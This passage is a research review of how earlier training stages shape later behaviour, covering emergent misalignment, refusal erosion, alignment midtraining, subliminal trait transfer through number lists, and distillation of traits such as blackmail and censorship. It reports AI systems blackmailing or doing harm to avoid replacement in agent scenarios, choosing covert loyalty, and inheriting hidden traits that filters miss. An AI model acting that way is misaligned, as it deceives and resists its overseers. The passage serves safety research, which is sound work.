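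A model that passed this test may still be vulnerable. The affected models usually became misaligned late, after learning most of the coding task, so longer training might produce misalignment in others. The effect also depends on the data. When the team fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly more misaligned. This is partly a direct effect of the training, because medical advice overlaps with the test's questions about harm and safety. But seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test of common misconceptions, which is better evidence that the effect had spread beyond the training task.

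## Experiments that change one earlier stage and hold the later ones fixed

Models from different families differ in too many ways to show which part of their history matters. A cleaner design is to copy one checkpoint several times, train each copy on different data for a single stage, and then put every copy through identical later stages. These copies, or branches, share an architecture, a tokenizer and all earlier training, so the stage that differed is the only systematic cause of any difference between the finished models.

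Researchers can also test the branches just before the shared stages begin. If the branches already behave differently, a later difference may have persisted from the earlier stage. If they behave alike and then diverge under identical training, the earlier stage must have changed the weights in a way the tests didn't detect.

This design takes a lot of compute when the changed stage is pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reduced the compute needed by making ten separate changes to the data of a single run, which together altered 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens. The paper reports almost no interference between the changes. But a single run produces only one model, so this method is better for showing what a model learned from each change than for showing how branches respond to later training.

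### Six final windows and refusal erosion

Lu and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained six copies of it, each on 500 million tokens from a different source, about 1% of the earlier total. The sources were general web text, web text filtered differently, prose about norms and AI governance, safety text, mathematical web pages and synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

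All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers. The DPO data rewarded helpfulness and did not target refusal.

The researchers measured refusal erosion, the share of harmful requests a model refuses after SFT minus the share it refuses after the next stage. The web branch refused 89.5% after SFT and lost 32.2 points under DPO, ending at 57.3%. The safety branch refused 88.2% after SFT and lost 24.0 points, ending at 64.2%. Comparing only the final rates would not have shown that the safety branch started slightly lower.

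| Set of harmful requests | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

These figures exclude test requests that also appeared in the sources of the safety text. The team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and a trained classifier gave the same result on 97–99% of answers. A model with no final window lost 37.8 points, so even the extra web text reduced erosion a little.

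The content of the window mattered. The filtered web text and the mathematics gave no protection. The prose about norms did not protect consistently, even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, which counts against the idea that the safety branch had just memorised refusals. The result for the educational text is harder to explain, because the text was not about safety, yet after DPO its branch had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's.

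The six branches were close but not identical after SFT, and DPO drove them much further apart. No branch differed significantly from the safety branch after SFT, though with three seeds each, only large differences would have been significant. Across all six branches, the ratio F of variance between branches to variance within them was 3.3 after SFT, just above the usual threshold for significance, and rose to 16.4 after DPO.

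DPO changed the weights of the web and safety branches by the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer, so a smaller weight change does not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. The team did not find the mechanism.

### Order, reinforcement learning and dose

To test whether the safety text had to come last, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the filtered web text and the safety text, in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, erosion on the three sets was 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points. When it came first, the further 500 million tokens of web text removed the protection, and erosion was 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, about the same as without any safety text.

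The difference also appeared under RL. The team trained the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward for correct answers. Both learned about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, so the safety branch had not lost plasticity. But refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points.

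Pythia-1B, a model from another family, gave a similar result when forked at about 50 billion tokens. Erosion under DPO was 25.3 points in the branch trained on web text and 10.5 points in the branch trained on safety text. The safety branch started 4.7 points lower, so the two branches are less well matched than those in the OLMo comparison.

The effect faded as the window became a smaller share of training. At the 49-billion-token fork, the safety text reduced erosion by 9.1 points on the full set of requests. At 504 billion tokens, the same window was 0.1% of earlier training, and the reduction was 3.0 points. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.5, so the reduction may have been zero. At 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. Models at later forks were also further along in training, so the team tested window size separately by shortening the window at the 49-billion-token fork.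 A window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none.

By this measure, midtraining is large enough to matter. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% as many as its pretraining. But Lu and colleagues tested only models with about a billion weights, and the effect may not depend only on midtraining's size relative to pretraining.

The OLMo safety branch also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on four tests of ability. When a classifier scored the answers themselves for harmfulness, the branches differed weakly at most. The safety text therefore preserved the model's tendency to refuse, but there is little evidence that it made the answers less harmful.

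### Early exposure to the target data

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a similar hidden difference in what a model forgets. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on text about music and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, they also mixed part or all of the music data into pretraining, where the models saw it once.

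After post-training, all the models had nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had a lower loss on it, so they had forgotten less. This advantage could have come from seeing more music in total, so the team fixed the total at one pass and split it between pretraining and post-training. With the total fixed, moving music into pretraining raised the loss on music right after post-training but still lowered it after the chemistry stage. The best split depends on whether a developer cares more about the model as released or after someone else fine-tunes it.

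Early exposure also helped when the target data was instructions instead of music, across a wide range of training settings, and in models with a billion weights. Mixing 1% general text into post-training, or using dropout during it, improved the small models further. Feng and colleagues measured loss rather than behaviour and did not test RL as the final stage.

They explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network. Some of its features matter for all three tasks, while others are active only on the target data. A feature's strength is the product of two weights, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If pretraining leaves both at zero, post-training can't move either, so the network has to fit the target data by altering shared features. Later fine-tuning overwrites those changes.

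When a small share α of the pretraining data is target data, a specialised feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ during pretraining. If β is 40 and α is 2%, the effective strength is 0.8. If pretraining learns every feature stronger than 0.5, it learns this one, and post-training can build on it. The chemistry data doesn't activate the feature, so its slope is zero in the final stage and the network retains it. Real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so the theory probably exaggerates the contrast between some exposure and none.

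Differences in later training may explain why these findings differ from Lu and colleagues' order control, where early safety text had no effect. Feng and colleagues' models saw the target data again in post-training, and this repeated exposure could build on the features already present. In the order control, half a billion tokens of other text followed the safety text before SFT began.

Bordt and Pawelczyk's results also suggest that models forget much of what they see early. Repeating test questions four times in pretraining raised the final model's score on them by only about one point, compared with 19 points for questions repeated 144 times. Hidden marks in the training data were easier to detect when the model had seen them later in training.

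### Synthetic training before pretraining

Some effects of a very early stage do last. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained new networks for 500 steps on artificial bracket sequences, in which each closing bracket matched an earlier opening one. They then pretrained the networks on ordinary text and compared them with networks that had skipped the bracket training.

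The team trained models of three sizes, from 500 million to 3 billion weights, on four mixtures of pretraining text. After about 21 billion tokens, the models that began with brackets averaged higher on ten benchmarks in 11 of the 12 combinations, usually by one or two points. On one mixture, a model with 3 billion weights that began with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one that didn't scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The lead remained after 100 billion tokens, when the bracket stage made up about 1% of training. A model with 7 billion weights gained less, 0.6 points on average.

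Replacing the brackets with 500 steps of ordinary text had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from extra training. A bad first stage could also do lasting harm. Models with 3 billion weights that began by learning to remove duplicates from lists scored 7.2 points lower on average, even though pretraining was about twenty times as long as that first stage.

Earlier researchers had argued that training on brackets teaches a model something like grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent improvement in grammar, but they found a lower loss in all 12 combinations on a test of repeating a list from earlier in a text. The useful artificial tasks all required the model to find a particular earlier position, which removing duplicates does not. The effect may have lasted, while the effect of Lu and colleagues' early safety text did not, because predicting ordinary text constantly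 involves looking back but seldom involves refusing.

The grammar results also show that a single checkpoint can be misleading. For each of the 12 combinations, the team compared the effect at the last checkpoint with the average effect over six checkpoints from the second half of pretraining. The effect on grammar changed direction in half the cases. One model seemed to gain 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but had lost an average of 0.3 points across the six. The effect on the benchmark average did not change direction in any case.

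This warning also applies to Lu and colleagues' study. Their three seeds repeated SFT and DPO but not the final window, so each main branch comes from one pretrained checkpoint. A chance result is less likely because the same overall pattern appeared in three related branches that each had a separate checkpoint. These were the branch with safety text last in the order control, a branch that saw the safety text only once, and the Pythia branch.

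### Reversion to earlier behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They compare the training datasets to springs joined end to end, where a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring and stretches less under the same pull. In their theory, if the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little new training should disturb the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

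The theorem behind the spring law treats the model as an ideal compressor of all its training data at once, which leaves out the order of the data. Lu and colleagues' order control shows that order can matter a great deal, so the spring law can't fully explain how real models forget.

Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The drop slowed after the first few hundred negative examples, which the team interprets as the model nearing its pretrained behaviour. The drop was faster in larger models. It was also faster in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, which the team compared at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The TinyLlama comparison changes only the length of pretraining,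 and it agrees with Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining can make a model easier to disturb.

The experiment does not clearly separate reversion from ordinary learning, because the negative examples directly taught the behaviour that the test measured. Fine-tuning on unrelated data would be a better test.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on text generated by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. They take this as evidence that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. But the earlier checkpoint's text may have been more predictable, which would also lower the loss.

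### Text about AI before post-training

If later training tends to weaken alignment, developers might do better to introduce it earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the pretraining text about AI. It compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

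Each test question described a scenario and offered two actions. In one example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training. The team had written the synthetic documents about scenarios from the first set of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
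|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. On the first set of questions, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the positive documents. Post-training therefore did not erase the difference. Its safety examples mostly covered misuse and toxic language, so it included little training on the deception and pursuit of power that the questions tested.

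After post-training, the model with extra documents about bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. This goes against the simple idea that models copy the AI systems they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of a bad behaviour if it has learned to represent that behaviour clearly.

Adding the positive documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing checkpoint. The method lowered scores on seven tests of ability by at most 4 points. The error bars reflect variation across eight prompt wordings, not across repeated pretraining runs. The models also chose between two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent.

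In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that an earlier stage can change what a model learns from identical fine-tuning. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different model spec (a written description of how a model should behave). Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but the reason given was a liking for affordable things in one and for American things in the other.

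The team then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Midtraining on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, and midtraining determined which one the model generalised to.

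Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent this. Midtraining on a spec about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Models that skipped midtraining but had fine-tuning with written reasoning are a fairer comparison, and they acted harmfully 48% and 14% of the time, respectively. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, Qwen3 reached almost zero with or without midtraining, so midtraining no longer had an advantage on this test.

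### When later training outweighs the earlier stage

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents in an imitation of a production pipeline. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

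On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the two midtrained models were about equally aligned on most tests. The model trained on good behaviour did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on bad behaviour did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model without midtraining. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In both kinds of realistic test, the amount of RL mattered more than the midtraining.

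OpenAI presents these as early negative results. The documents were all fictional scenarios of one type, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Omitting safety training made the effect of midtraining easier to isolate, but the experiment therefore did not test Li and colleagues' finding that midtraining makes safety training work better.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the conditions under which midtraining fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then instruction-tuned all the models and trained them on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

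When following the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time after charter midtraining and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the other kind of midtraining. This reproduces the cheese result in a much larger model. The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. These cases totalled fewer than 100,000 tokens, compared with 190 million tokens of midtraining, but they reduced charter-following from 90% to 13% and choosing the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

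The two-weight linear model from the theory section behaves similarly. More than one solution fit a single training example, so the starting weights determined the result, and a second example removed their influence. The ambiguous voyages also fit more than one motive, and a few clear cases settled which it was. On this view, midtraining works best on questions that the later data does not settle.

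Midtraining on a seven-clause charter did not work reliably. In one test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the clauses. After charter midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain was smaller when the midtraining documents described these clauses without showing an AI following them. In a separate test with invented programming rules, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models follow the others less.

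The effect of midtraining also depended on the fine-tuning method. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after SFT, but by only 8 points after RL on the same ambiguous task. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

| Study | Largest model | Earlier text about AI | Later training | Tests | Effect after later training |
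|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | 5.5 billion tokens | SFT and DPO | Choices between two written actions | Large |
| Li and colleagues | 32 billion | 41 million tokens in the scaling test | SFT | Email agent facing replacement | Large, but gone in one model after much SFT |
| OpenAI | Size of o4-mini | 340 million tokens | SFT and RL on reasoning tasks | Written choices, conversations and agent tasks | Small on written choices, none on average for agents |
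| Baines and colleagues | About 110 billion | Up to 1 billion tokens | SFT, with RL in some tests | Choices of crew and invented programming rules | Large only when later data was ambiguous |

Model size does not explain the disagreement, since the effect was large in models with 6.9, 32 and 110 billion weights. RL is a more likely explanation. OpenAI used it and found little lasting effect, and Baines and colleagues saw the effect shrink when they replaced SFT with RL. But RL does not always remove the influence of an earlier stage. Lu and colleagues' safety branch kept its advantage through RL on arithmetic, and Baines and colleagues cite Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, who found that the benefits of training on documents about a constitution persisted through RL.

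How close the test is to the midtraining documents probably matters too, because OpenAI's models still differed on the questions closest to the documents. OpenAI's tests also covered a wider range of behaviour than the other three studies' tests. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions with only one seed, and their instruction tuning was much shorter than a real developer's, so the exact percentages could change.

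A developer could easily miss the problem. The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time had learned the charter's rules about equally well, and in conversation both claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit.

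## Distillation: traits that pass through data, and the role of a shared start

In the experiments so far, traits passed from one stage to the next through weights. In distillation, they can pass only through data. The student's starting checkpoint still matters, because a student often picks up more from a teacher that started from the same checkpoint.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through training data that has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described it in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which has four steps:

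1. Give a language model a trait, for example with an instruction that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that is not a plain list of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of these answers. This copy is the student. Fine-tune another copy, the control, on numbers that the original model wrote without the instruction.
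4. Ask the student and the control to name their favourite animal.

The student names the teacher's animal more often than the control does. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the trait was misalignment, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. They could not pass traits between models that began from different random weights, which suggested that the teacher and student need a shared start.

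The effect can be very large, but it varies by trait and model. In one of van der Weijden and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on data from teachers that preferred those animals. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none.

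Filtering the data is difficult because the numbers look ordinary. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from the control's, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a student model that starts from the teacher's initial weights.

The teacher begins at weights θ₀ and takes one small step of size ε in the direction Δ_T that most reduces its own training loss. That loss could measure how rarely it names owls. On any input x, its outputs f then change by about

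f(x; θ_T) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ ε J Δ_T

where J is the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student also begins at θ₀ and takes a small gradient step, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its step is

Δ_S ≈ ηε Jᵀ J Δ_T

and the overlap between the two directions is

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ ηε ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step does not point away from the teacher's. To a first approximation, the student's step also can't raise the loss that the teacher trained on. This holds for any input x, including a list of numbers. The overlap between the two steps is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for that input.

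If the student starts from a different checkpoint, the argument no longer holds. Its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the teacher's preference for owls, and its slopes differ too. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer in this case, but it doesn't guarantee it.

The three-weight network from the first section illustrates both cases. Its checkpoints A and B behave identically, but their weights differ. When a teacher is trained from A until its refusal is 0.5, the weight that refusal shares with answer length falls to 0.71, which lowers the length to 0.71 too. Two students, one starting from A and one from B, are then trained to match the teacher's length but not its refusal. The student from A still ends with a refusal of 0.84. The student from B ends at 0.98, having moved in the teacher's direction by about a tenth as much.

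### Many steps, and traits that stay hidden

The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora tested whether the overlap lasts beyond the first step in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same initial weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.

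The student never saw a digit or a label, but it classified digits with 55% accuracy on average over 100 seeds, where guessing would give 10%. Its updates overlapped only very slightly with the direction that improves digit classification (the average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction), but the overlap was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak push in a consistent direction was therefore enough to teach the task.

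In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derived a similar guarantee for this kind of network, and transfer in their experiments required shared initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer between language models requires them too, because the teacher turns a trait into number patterns in an essentially random way that only a model with the same structure can reverse.

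A shared start does not guarantee transfer. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared quantum networks with ordinary ones. They trained a network on digits and pictures of clothing, then taught a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. A student that started from the unaltered network learned to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. Two ordinary convolutional networks passed on almost none of the confusion, so the teacher's change hardly showed in the outputs the student saw. In the digit experiment with extra outputs, transfer also weakened when the teacher had moved very far from the shared start.

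The fine-tuning method also affects transfer. In three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found transfer with low-rank adapters and the Adam optimiser, but none with full fine-tuning or with plain SGD. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got transfer with SGD in a much smaller model, even with full fine-tuning, after tuning the learning rate. The earlier failures may therefore be due more to the chosen settings than to a firm limit.

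### Separating the shared properties

A teacher and student that start from the same model share their initial random weights, pretraining data, data order, size and architecture. Tang and colleagues varied these properties in the most thorough test so far, mostly with Pythia-160M and its PolyPythia variants.

The team fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The students trained on 10,000 number lists from a teacher, and the controls trained on lists from the teacher's base model. The team then measured the probability each model gave the animal's name on 50 new sentences of the same kind.

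Many combinations of training settings produce no transfer, so an average could hide a real effect in the others. The team therefore counted the students whose probability was higher than that of every control for the same pair of models and the same animal. Chance alone would rarely produce this result in more than about 2–6% of runs, depending on the comparison. The last two columns give the gain over the matching control, in percentage points, for only the students that passed this test.

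| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
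| Different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is well above chance, so transfer does not require any of these shared properties. But the medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls. When both properties were changed in Pythia, 81% of the runs failed, and half of the successful ones gained less than a point.

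The rows also cover different mixtures of animals and settings, so the team made matched comparisons. For the dog preference in Pythia, sharing only the initial weights increased transfer by an average of 6.8 points over sharing neither the weights nor the data order. Sharing only the data order gave no significant advantage in average transfer. Among pairs that shared only initial weights, successful students gained a median of 10.4 points for dogs but only 0.4 for pigs.

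In OLMo, sharing initial weights gave no detectable advantage. Transfer between different models was about equally strong whether they shared initial weights, pretraining data or neither. The test differs slightly from the one in Pythia. The OLMo models with shared initial weights trained on different text, while the Pythia models saw the same text in a different order. Training on different text may make two models differ more than reordering the same text does. The OLMo results also cover only one animal, the elephant.

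"A shared start" can mean the same random weights before pretraining or the same checkpoint before distillation, and the shared checkpoint matters much more for this kind of transfer. The two models in the second row of either group began pretraining with the same random weights but had drifted apart by the time distillation began. Only the same-model pairs started distillation from a single checkpoint, as the theorem requires, and they had a large advantage over the other pairs in both families.

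Even an identical training recipe doesn't reproduce a checkpoint. When the team retrained Pythia-160M with the same initial weights and data order on different hardware, transfer between the original and the rerun was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders. Small numerical differences probably accumulated during pretraining, as in Kwok and colleagues' experiments with tiny amounts of noise.

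The team also found that three released PolyPythia models, labelled as having different initial weights from Pythia-160M, had been trained from the same weights, so they had to train new models for this part of the comparison. Any earlier study that used those three models to isolate the effect of initial weights needs rechecking, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* may be one of them.

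### How a different model can pick up the trait

Part of the signal may be simple enough for other models to learn. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in each list with random draws, weighted only by how often the teacher began a list with each number, which removed any pattern in their order. Students built on the same model as the teacher still showed 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier work on larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. If different models associate some of the same numbers with the same words, frequencies could carry a trait between them, while subtler patterns would need a shared checkpoint. The team did not test this directly.

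The advantage of a shared checkpoint disappeared in another form of distillation, where the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. All the Pythia-160M students gained more than their controls, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. In tests with other sizes and families, transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more from the other model than from a teacher built on its own checkpoint.

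The trait is less hidden here because, although the text doesn't mention the animal, the teacher's probabilities include the probability of its name. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing 43 animal-name tokens sharply reduced transfer. After the removal, some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model, but there was almost none from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. So a shared checkpoint may matter most when the data contains no direct information about the trait, although the team could not rule out that related tokens still carried some of that information.

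### Good teachers and good students

A checkpoint can be good at passing on a preference and bad at acquiring one. Tang and colleagues took 13 checkpoints from the later part of a model's pretraining and tried every pairing of teacher and student, in 13 such grids. They found that transfer was roughly a product:

transfer from t to s ≈ a_t × b_s

where a_t measures how well checkpoint t works as a teacher and b_s how well checkpoint s works as a student. This explained 79–96% of the variation among pairs left out of the fit. For example, numbers from Pythia-160M's checkpoint at step 85,000 had a stronger effect on later checkpoints than on that checkpoint itself, which acquired little from any teacher.

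When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, checkpoints could teach a preference earlier in training than they could learn one. Teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference to much later students, but students from step 2,000 picked up almost nothing from much later teachers.

A model that fails to pass a trait to itself may still pass traits to another model or pick them up from one. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested Ministral only as its own teacher, so their result can't show that Ministral is immune to traits in other models' data, or that other models could safely learn from its data.

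### Hereditary traits in Gemini

Animal preferences are easy to test cleanly, but developers care about traits they find in their own models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models come from pretraining and SFT together rather than from later stages such as RL. Removing the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait works poorly as a remedy, and Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (Engels and Nanda, June 2026) investigated why.

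They studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT and that Olmo 3 lacks at the same stage:

- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- Blackmail: the model blackmails someone in an artificial scenario where it acts as an agent.

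To find the source of each trait, they swapped parts of the two models' training. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, along with the original answers written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and collected other sets of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set, so only the teacher differed between runs.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it was trained on Olmo's original ones. With the other teachers, the student's scores also moved toward the teacher's. These two traits therefore came mainly from the answers, not the pretrained weights.

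Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The pretrained Gemini also scored well above the pretrained Olmo after training on the same Olmo data, so here the starting checkpoint does seem to contribute.

### Why replacing answers worked better than deleting them

Engels and Nanda then looked for the prompts responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced the trait, and swapping the two sources removed it. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts. But when they deleted these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, both traits remained almost unchanged.

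Deleting examples leaves the model without direct evidence of how to behave on such prompts, so it generalises from the remaining answers, which come from the same teacher. Replacing the answers gives it evidence for a different behaviour. Engels and Nanda could not tell what in the remaining answers carries the trait. The filter might have missed mild versions of the trait, or the model might infer from the answers as a whole what kind of assistant it should be.

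They count the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initial weights. Tang and colleagues' finding that traits can pass between models with different initial weights weakens that argument. A better reason to doubt subliminal learning here is that the answers are full texts, which leave much more room for ordinary generalisation than lists of numbers do.

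*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced the filtering result with open models from different families. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every run of a similar scenario. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before training on Gemma's answers.

| Training on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts | Blackmail rate after training |
|---|---|
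| All answers kept | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Conmy also transferred Chinese political censorship from Qwen3.5-9B to a small Llama base model. A filter found only four examples about sensitive Chinese topics among 20,000 and removed them. The student still denied about 35% of documented facts on such topics, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced the denial rate to about 5%.

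The result depended on the student as well as the teacher. Training the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's answers produced blackmail in at most 1% of runs, compared with 26% for Nemotron. Nemotron is much larger and had already been post-trained, so this comparison doesn't show which property of the starting model made the difference.

### Attributing a habit to a checkpoint

When several models share a habit, such as the creature words in successive GPT models, the cause could be a common checkpoint or a common teacher. To separate the two effects, a developer needs to train the same checkpoint on another teacher's answers and a different checkpoint on the original answers. If the habit depends on the answers, as date confusion did in Gemini, a different checkpoint probably won't remove it. If it changes with the checkpoint while the answers stay the same, as negative emotion did, a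 different teacher may not be enough to remove it.

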